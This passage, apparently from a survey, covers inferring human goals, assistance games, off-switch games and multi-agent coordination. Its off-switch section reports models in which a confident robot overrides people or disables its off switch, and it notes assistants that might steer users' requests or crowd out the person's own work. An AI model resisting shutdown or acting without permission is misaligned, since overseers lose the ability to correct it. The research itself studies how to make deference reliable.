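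Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random error. Every test used 8,000 demonstrations in grid worlds. A neural network served as the planner, and the researchers adjusted the reward function until the network's behaviour matched the demonstrator's. They tried two ways of ruling out absurd answers. One gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks. The other gave it no rewards but first trained it to plan perfectly, which built in the assumption that people are good at what they do. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function.

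| How the observer models the demonstrator | Average over all twelve | Boltzmann demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67% | 9% |
| Network, assumes the Boltzmann rule | 80% | 91% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 91% |
| Network, starts from perfect planning, then learns | 86% | 91% |
| Network, learns without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning | 72% | 9% |

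Without known rewards or a sensible starting point, the method was nearly useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. With either one, learning the demonstrator's biases did better on average than a fixed assumption about them. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the network planned imperfectly. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, the exact planner collected 98% of the reward, and the network that learned from known tasks collected 87%. They concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network. That holds for demonstrators without random error, but the exact planner did so badly with some of the noisy ones that both learning methods beat it on average.

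Most newer methods assume a particular kind of limit and fit its details to each person. When Kim and colleagues did this with planning depth, they predicted people's actions better but inferred much the same rewards.

### If there is no fixed utility function to find

The problems described so far concern how to find a person's reward function, assuming that a definite one exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since Tan Zhi-Xuan also led the work on SIPS.

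Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete, and they cite experiments in which people show such preferences. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not regard the two as equally good. If the options were equally good, a small bonus for moving should settle the choice, but it may well not. A reward function gives every option a single number, so it has to rank one option above the other or make them equal. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule and sees people in this position split evenly will conclude that the two options are equally good.

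Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people form preferences by evaluating their options against several separate standards, such as freedom and security, and weighing these against each other where possible. The resulting preference does not include the reasons behind it, so an observer who knows only the preference cannot easily predict whether the person would want a new option. Choices alone may also contain too little information to recover those reasons. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest".

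*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences form partly through their interactions, including those with AI systems. An observer that influences people is therefore measuring preferences it has helped to create. Testing only whether people get what they say they want cannot distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has changed what they want.

This objection applies most strongly to attempts to infer everything a person values and then act on it, and much less to inferring that a host is laying the table for three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that within a particular task people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other, so a reward function can represent what they want. Many of the goals studied in inverse planning are similarly limited, such as getting a gem, spelling a word or tidying a kitchen. They can be described as target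 states, without assigning a number to every possible outcome.

Goal inference can also use richer descriptions of goals. A reward function can keep a separate score for each value, or give a range instead of a single number, so that the machine can recognise when the person has no settled preference and leave the choice to them. Rules about sequences of events can represent goals that depend on what happened earlier, such as keeping a promise. The observer can still look for the goal that best explains the person's actions. But more flexible descriptions fit more behaviour, so the observer needs stronger assumptions to choose between possible goals. At the extreme, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one could say that they wanted exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

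Treating goals as specific to a task creates a further problem for a machine that works across many tasks. If it infers a separate reward function for each request and tries to maximise the total, it has a reason to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such a machine should have no preference between outcomes that belong to different sequences of requests, so that it gains nothing by changing what the user asks for. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

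## Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

A helper often has to act before it knows what the other person wants. In the corridor, it could fetch the drink that now seems more likely, ask, or keep watching. The posterior gives the probability of each drink, but the right choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much the helper could still learn.

### The assistance game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) turned this into a planning problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person chooses a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. It may do nothing on its turn. Each action by either of them earns a reward, possibly negative, that depends on the person's goal, and the assistant tries to maximize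 the expected total.

In this model, the person follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for every goal and state. The person does not adjust this policy to influence the assistant, so if the assistant knew the goal, it could predict the person's responses like any other effect of its own actions and use standard planning methods. When it doesn't know the goal, it could be in any of several situations that look the same and differ only in what the person wants. Computer scientists call a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. An action in a POMDP can be useful because it changes the world or because it gives the assistant information it will need later.

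Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so probably no fast method works in every case. Their proof relies on people whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help. Real people's actions usually reveal more, so Fern and colleagues also studied an easier case, in which the person can reach the goal alone, accepts any offer that suits it, and loses nothing by declining the rest.

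In that case, the simple rule of always offering the help that the person is most likely to accept works well. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would take more chances to help, but the average number of extra chances is at most the *entropy* of the goals, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For 16 equally likely goals, the entropy is 4, so the rule misses at most four chances on average, however long the task.

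*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made the person a second player, who can also take the assistant into account. At the start, the person learns θ, a set of numbers that fixes the reward function, while the robot knows only how likely each θ is. In every round t, both see the state s, choose actions a and b, and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

expected value of Σ γᵗ × R(s, a, b; θ)

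where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot does not take over the person's tastes. If it learns that someone wants coffee, its reward comes from that person getting coffee.

The best pair of policies in this game depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history. However, this result assumes the two players agreed on their policies beforehand, which people and machines can rarely do.

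### Act, ask or wait

Suppose in the corridor that bringing the right drink earns 10 points, bringing the wrong one loses 20, and asking loses 2 and always gets a true answer. If the probability of tea is p, bringing tea is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The posteriors are those for β = 1 and equal priors.

| Steps seen so far | Probability of tea | Bring tea now | Ask first |
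|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −5 | 8 |
| Left | 0.88 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Left, left | 0.982 | 9.5 | 8 |

The helper should ask after one step and act after two. Asking and acting are equally good when the helper's guess has a probability of about 0.93 of being right. If the penalty for a wrong drink were only 5, this threshold would drop to 0.87, and the helper could act after one step.

A third option is to keep watching. After one step to the left, there is a 79% chance that the next step is also to the left, and a second step left would make acting worth 9.5. If the person steps right instead, the posterior returns to 0.50 and the helper can still ask, which is worth 8. Waiting is therefore worth about 9.2 on average, and is better than acting or asking now as long as the delay reduces that value by less than about 1.2. To work this out, the helper has to consider what it will know after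 the next step as well as what it knows now.

Many systems average the cost of each action over the possible goals, much as Ying and colleagues averaged over the possible places for a key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this shortcut in CLIPS, which sensibly kept both likely gems within reach in the gem maze. But averaging gives a helper no reason to ask a question just to learn the answer.

The threshold also assumes the posterior is right. If the person's β is really 0.5, two steps to the left justify a probability of only 0.88. A helper that assumes β = 1 will bring tea when it should ask.

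### Actions that teach

People who know a helper is watching can make their goals easier to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it the task. A good teacher would also show it where the spare supplies are and what happens to a pot left on the heat.

The paper works through an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that sees this learns only that θ is below one half, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot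 makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. So a robot that assumes expert behaviour gives its users a reason to behave differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions for each condition, the robot drew better conclusions from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good spots. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its path, which most people would not know.

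When a robot interprets people's actions, it can also take into account that they may be trying to teach it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve these games with exponentially less computation and without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the person acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching and earned more reward.

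*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot's initial belief about a person's goal can prevent the person from achieving it. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape has to do this, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to start at the side or on top, so the probability that the person wants the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes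 the tall shape, so the person can't get the wide shape with either move.

Their method models a person who foresees this. Someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better by starting on top, because that removes all doubt about what the robot should do. A block at the side then signals the wide shape. A robot that expects people to reason like this will be certain of the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. The person and the robot reason about each other for one round, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

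The method guarantees the best result only if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The paperclip example doesn't meet the second condition, because teaching carries a penalty of 0.02. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation on the block example, not with people.

They argue that this kind of robot gives people more control, whether or not those people mean to teach, because it responds more strongly to what people do. Their example suggests a drawback. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time and, when they want the tall one, they start at the side half the time without thinking about the robot. The teaching-aware robot would then get the shape wrong in 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 20% for the ordinary robot.

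### A limit on learning to signal

A person and an assistant who work together for a long time could learn their signals through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person acts on a preference, which may differ from the last round's. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. The researchers compared the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

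They found fast learning algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that amount, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero as play continues. This shortfall shrinks faster if the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new policy.

They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share. For example, a person might be able to make three gestures, and an assistant might be able to cook twenty dishes, each of which suits some of the person's moods. They must choose a dish for each gesture so that as many moods as possible have a suitable dish. This is the *maximum coverage problem*, and in 1998 Uriel Feige showed that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' limit therefore holds unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast programs using random choices could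 solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The limit concerns the hardest games, and many real tasks may allow much better results. The positive result requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which is a demanding condition. It also requires that preferences not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If an adversary chooses each new preference to exploit the players' habits, then in some games they keep losing a fixed share of the reward however long they practise.

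### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is set in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, using a blueprint the assistant cannot see. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point and doing so incorrectly loses one, whether the person or the assistant does it. The assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to learn the goal from what the person builds and corrects.

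Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a simulated person using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lost points. The points also depended on what the person did, so it was hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding extra encouragement to place correct ones helped a little. But the researchers warn that an assistant with this reward might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

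Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program knows the rules and the aim of the game, while an assistant does not know the blueprint or what the person will do next. The network therefore learns to predict both. From everything that has happened so far, it estimates:

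- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's next action
- which actions by the assistant look promising
- how many points the two players will still earn

To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws a response from its predictions about the person, and scores the result by averaging over the houses it predicts are possible. During training, the network learns to predict the real blueprint and the person's real actions, and to suggest the actions that the search selected.

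The table shows the results with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computing time during play. In a smaller test, a version without memory of earlier events barely helped.

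The network trains on thousands of simulated games to predict a person's probable goal directly from their actions. This avoids working out what the person would plan for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but the assistant's inferences then depend heavily on how the simulated person behaves.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of the person. Two learned to build as well as possible, one of them in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games. The other three used *piKL*, which adds a search for good moves to an imitation model. The table shows one or two of each kind. A lower prediction error means the model gave more probability to what people actually did.

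| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes, alone |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models built much faster than people and predicted them badly, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful across the simulated partners. Imitation predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The piKL models came closest to people overall and produced the best assistants. In this task, a planner combined with a few hours of human data was a better basis for helping than a purely rational model with some noise.

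In the final test, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with a program that imitated a human assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

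The study is small, and the imitator was a weak comparison because it learned from only nine games with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on people's ratings, as many chatbots are, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate. Still, the participants were real people building houses the assistant had never seen, which is much closer to ordinary use than most tests of goal inference.

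### Accepting correction

Some researchers also value uncertainty about goals because it may make a machine accept correction. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee after someone switches it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out Stuart Russell's alternative, in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

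*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of U with every negative outcome replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U might be positive or negative. This result requires the person's decision to depend on U. If the robot were switched off at random, it would learn nothing about U and have no reason to wait.

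The drinks example shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident. Bringing tea is again worth 10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, but this time the person can stop the robot without penalty. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Probability of tea | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
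| 0.982 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person decides perfectly, the gain from waiting falls from 2.4 to 0.4 and then to zero. The robot waits for a fallible person at 0.88 but overrides them at 0.982. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled human error with the Boltzmann rule. They proved that a robot certain of U has a reason to act without permission unless the person is perfectly rational.

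Sometimes a machine should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a confident robot will behave this way even when it is wrong. The observer in the corridor was 98% sure that a person heading for the fire exit wanted tea, because the exit was not on its list of possible goals. A robot is therefore least likely to defer when a flawed model has made it wrongly certain, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

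Later work has made the conditions for deference more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone is not enough, as the robot at 0.982 shows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a gap that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also noticed. If the robot can get the same information another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide.

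At 0.982, the robot also has no reason to wait, even for a person who never errs, if the delay or interruption causes a loss of more than 0.4.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete files for a person. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

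| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst fail harmlessly. So the assistant's best policy is sometimes to act without asking, even though both players want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

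Garber and colleagues found games in which telling the person more makes the assistant defer less. Giving the assistant less information or letting the two exchange short messages can have the same effect. Deference is guaranteed to be among the best policies if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on all of it. Either condition would be hard to meet when the assistant has far more data than its user.

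In these models, a robot defers only when doing so is the best way to serve the person, so if it is wrong about what serves the person, it can also lose its reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* describes a method, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that does not depend on uncertainty. It would give a machine incomplete preferences, like those of the person who could not rank freedom against security, so that it had no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such a machine could be certain of its goal and still have no reason to resist shutdown.

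## Coordinating with a partner who is also inferring

In an assistance game, only the helper has to infer what its partner wants. When two agents are adjusting to each other, the best action for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and that expectation depends on what it thinks the other expects.

Suppose two people walk towards each other down a corridor and both step to the window side. Each knows that the other wants to get past, but neither can work out from this what to do next. They will pass only if one moves to the wall side and the other stays. What each does depends on their order of theory of mind. Someone of order 0 simply reacts to where the other person is standing, while someone of a higher order assumes that the other person reasons one level less deeply.

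| Order | Expects the other person to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay by the window | Moves to the wall |
| 1 | Move to the wall | Stays by the window |
| 2 | Stay by the window | Moves to the wall |
| 3 | Move to the wall | Stays by the window |

Two people who reason to the same depth always make the same choice, so they block each other whatever that depth is. Reasoning one level further helps only if the other person doesn't do the same. They do better if each tosses a coin to decide whether to move, which gives them a 50% chance of passing at each attempt and a 97% chance of passing within five.

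### Nested models and their cost

One way to handle the regress is to model it explicitly. In an ordinary POMDP, the kind of planning problem used for assistants, other agents appear only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes an *interactive POMDP*, which adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state. The model can include what the other agent wants, what it can see and what it believes.

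Their example is a game with two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger worth −100. A player can listen for the tiger, for a payoff of −1, and hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, a lone player is 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 on average.

With a second player, those growls may be out of date, because the tiger moves to a random door after anyone opens one. If the other player opened a door between the two growls, the earlier growl no longer helps locate the tiger, the probability falls to 85%, and opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5. The listener therefore has to estimate whether the other player has opened a door, which depends on what that player has heard and now believes.

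An agent's partner may also be estimating the agent's beliefs. To model its partner perfectly, the agent would have to model the partner's model of the agent, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that this leads to an impossibility result similar to that of the halting problem. They therefore stop the nesting at a chosen level. At level 0 an agent has beliefs only about the physical world, at level 1 it also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on.

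Even a few levels require a great deal of computation. If an agent considers M possible models of its partner at each of l levels, it has to solve roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 problems at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4, each already hard. Adding agents makes this worse. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that a method published the year before could find good plans for an agent interacting with four others, even when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

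*Level-k reasoning*, from behavioural game theory, needs much less computation because it considers only one kind of partner at each level. An agent at level k plans its best response to a partner at level k − 1, who is responding to someone at level k − 2, and so on down to level 0. This requires solving only k + 1 planning problems. The corridor table is an example. But an agent with a fixed assumption about its partner cannot discover that the assumption is wrong.

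### Planning as a group

The two people in the corridor could each ask what they should do as a pair, instead of predicting each other. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello and colleagues (2005) argue that human collaboration requires shared goals, coordinated plans and a motivation to share them, as well as understanding each other's goals.

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, turned such a *joint intention* into a planning method. Each agent imagines a single planner that controls both of them and maximises

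group reward = w × (agent 1's reward) + (1 − w) × (agent 2's reward)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Each agent then carries out its own part of the plan. The planner does not exist, but if both agents imagine the same one, their actions fit together. The plan also covers what each should do if an attempt to coordinate fails.

This works well when one joint plan is clearly best. In the corridor, two plans are equally good, and the agents need a way to settle on one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a grid game in which reaching a goal earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1. In one layout, one agent has to walk around the other and ends up with 7 points, while the other gets 9. With w = 0.5, the imagined planner scores the plans equally, whichever agent takes the longer route.

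The agents settle this by learning w. After each round, they use Bayes' rule to infer which w best explains what they both just did. If agent 1 took the longer route, both conclude that agent 2's reward counts for more, and they expect agent 1 to go around next time, even in a new layout. This gives them a convention without discussion, but it may not be fair, because an agent that holds out for the shorter route will get a larger share of the points in later rounds.

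Sometimes two options are equally good for both agents, such as both circling an obstacle clockwise or both circling it anticlockwise. Then w makes no difference, and the agents become more likely to repeat whatever worked before. This learning does not carry over to new layouts.

### Dividing the work in a kitchen

Even with a group plan, each agent must still work out which parts the others have taken on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this, *Bayesian Delegation*, in *Too many cooks*. They tested it in small simulated kitchens based on the game Overcooked, where the cooks all want the same dish but cannot talk. A recipe consists of subtasks such as taking a tomato to the knife or putting chopped lettuce on a plate.

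Each cook keeps a probability for every allocation of cooks to subtasks, including those in which several cooks share one. An allocation starts with probability zero if one of its subtasks isn't possible yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped. Among the others, those with quicker subtasks start with higher probabilities. The cook then updates these probabilities by inverse planning, using the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely everyone's latest actions would be under each allocation.

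In an example with invented figures, a tomato and a lettuce both need chopping, and all four allocations of the two cooks to the foods start out equally likely. Each cook steps towards the food it is working on 80% of the time. Cook 1 first steps towards the tomato while cook 2 makes a move that fits either food. Cook 2 then steps towards the lettuce while cook 1 makes a move that fits either.

| Allocation | Start | After cook 1's step | After cook 2's step |
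|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| Both tomato | 25% | 40% | 16% |
| Both lettuce | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 25% | 10% | 4% |

Both cooks can work out this table because it uses only actions they have both seen. Each cook ignores its own intentions and draws the inferences an outside observer would. They should therefore reach nearly the same probabilities, and neither has to consider what the other believes about it. The Bayesian Reciprocator, a model for agents whose interests differ, also relies on beliefs that are common knowledge.

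Each cook then acts on the most likely allocation. If the cooks have different subtasks, each predicts the other's route and plans around it, which is level-1 reasoning. If they share a subtask, each imagines a single planner controlling both of them, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model. This joint planning lets the cooks discover, for example, that they can pass food across a counter.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones, using three recipes in each of three kitchens. In one kitchen a counter separated the cooks completely, so neither could finish a dish alone. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 100. It also shows the number of reversals, in which a cook immediately undoes its last action, as people do when they dodge from side to side to pass each other in a corridor.

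| Method | Steps, two cooks | Reversals, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Same starting probabilities, no updating | 37.6 | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Updating, but all allocations equally likely at first | 50.4 | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Updating, but cooks never share a subtask | 71.6 | 13.1 | 67.2 |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 17.2 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, sensible starting probabilities mattered much more than inference. Cooks that never updated those probabilities took only about two steps longer, which is within the margin of error. Inference helped more with three cooks, and when two separated cooks made a salad. The separated cooks could combine the tomato, lettuce and plate in three orders, and if they did not learn from each other's actions, they could agree on an order only by luck.

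Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks that ignored each other took 71 steps, but when one of them was paired with a Bayesian Delegation cook, the pair took 59. Averaged over all types of partner, however, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps, hardly fewer than the 48.8 for the version that started with equal probabilities.

These partners were all programs, and people took part only as observers. Wang and colleagues showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked how likely it was that each cook was doing each subtask, alone or together. Bayesian Delegation matched their average answers better than the four other methods. In one scene, a cook carries a tomato to a counter, which could be to plate it or to free its hands for chopping lettuce. Both the people and the program were unsure at first and settled on plating after a few more steps. The researchers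 had chosen β to fit these same answers. The experiment also does not show whether people would find the program easy to cook with.

The cooks also have trouble recognising when they have finished their share of a joint subtask. A cook that has passed the lettuce over the counter for someone else to chop should move on, but it still treats the chopping as its own job.

### Teammates whose aims are unknown

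The cooks in these kitchens at least knew that everyone wanted the same dish. Members of a new team may not know what their teammates value. This also makes the team harder for an outsider to understand, because each member acts on what they believe about the others at the time, and those beliefs may be wrong.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a method that accounts for teammates' inferences about one another. It starts with a short list of *profiles*, reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. For every step in a recording of the team, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each member would have thought it that each teammate had each profile. It then does inverse reinforcement learning for one member at a time, taking those changing beliefs into account.

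One test used a simulated rescue team with a medic and an explorer, who had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. When the program assumed that each teammate believed the other wanted the opposite of their true goals, its estimates never converged. With three rough profiles (acting randomly, caring only about the job, or caring only about helping the teammate), it found reward functions that reproduced the team's behaviour about as well as when it knew the teammate's true rewards.

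However, the inferred reward functions were less accurate. Evacuating victims made up 63% of the medic's true reward weights but only 28% of the inferred ones, while standing by made up 3% of the true weights and 26% of the inferred ones. The medic often had to wait for the explorer, and the program seems to have partly mistaken this waiting for a preference. In another test, the simulated teammates began without knowing each other's goals, and the program again recovered similar behaviour. The method has not yet been tested on recordings of real people, whose possible goals would be harder to list.

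### Matching a partner's order

In the corridor table, two agents coordinate if their orders differ by one and fail if their orders are the same. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on Llama 3.3. An agent above order 0 uses the language model to predict what its partner will do, then to choose a response.

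In their matrix game, two players choose A or B for 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ. This is another form of the corridor problem. Every game started with both players on the same choice, so that they could not coordinate by luck at the start. The other tasks were two grids in which players had to get past each other and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen.

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 and compares their predicted actions with what the real partner does. One version relies on the simulated partner with the fewest wrong predictions. The other gives each simulated partner a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after every wrong prediction, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

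| Task | Orders differ by one | Other fixed pairs | Adaptive agent, fixed partner | Two adaptive agents, fewest mistakes | Two adaptive agents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, remembering last round (points) | 75 | 0 | 70–75 | 0 | 68 |
| Matrix game, remembering totals (points) | 75 | 0–22 | 70–75 | 0 | 64 |
| Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23–30 | 6–8 | 21 | 8 |
| Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7–8 | 30 | 7–11 | 27 | 9 |
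| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 | 44–58 | 51 | 51 |

The adaptive agent learns about its partner's order only when it predicts different actions from partners of different orders. In one cooking game, the players stayed out of each other's way for four steps, so the agent learned nothing about the order. Then both headed for the same spot by the pot. A partner of order 0 kept going, while a partner of order 1 waited, and the agent adjusted its weights accordingly. In the matrix game, partners of orders 0 and 2 often act alike, but mistaking one for the other does little harm because the best response to both is the same.

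The regress reappears when both agents are adaptive. In the version that chooses by fewest mistakes, both agents see the same history, so they draw the same conclusion, make the same choice and score nothing in the matrix game. The weighted version succeeds because its random choices eventually differ. A player without any theory of mind could do about as well by tossing a coin after each clash and repeating its choice after each success. This strategy loses one round on average and scores about 70, so the matrix game is a poor test of whether estimating a partner's order is worthwhile.

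Matching orders also mattered less in a version of the game with three options and more random answers from the language model. Pairs whose orders differed by one scored between 47 and 74, and the others scored between 35 and 66. Because the researchers changed the number of options and the randomness at the same time, it is unclear which made the difference. In Overcooked, when they paired each agent with a range of others, the adaptive agents took 48 and 49 steps on average, and an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also took 49.

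Simulations by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, suggest that cooperation does not require very deep reasoning. Agents of orders 0 to 4 played repeated games against each other. In the cooperative game, both players gained by choosing the same option, although each preferred a different one. Two agents of order 0 failed to coordinate, as did two of order 1, but going beyond order 2 brought no benefit.

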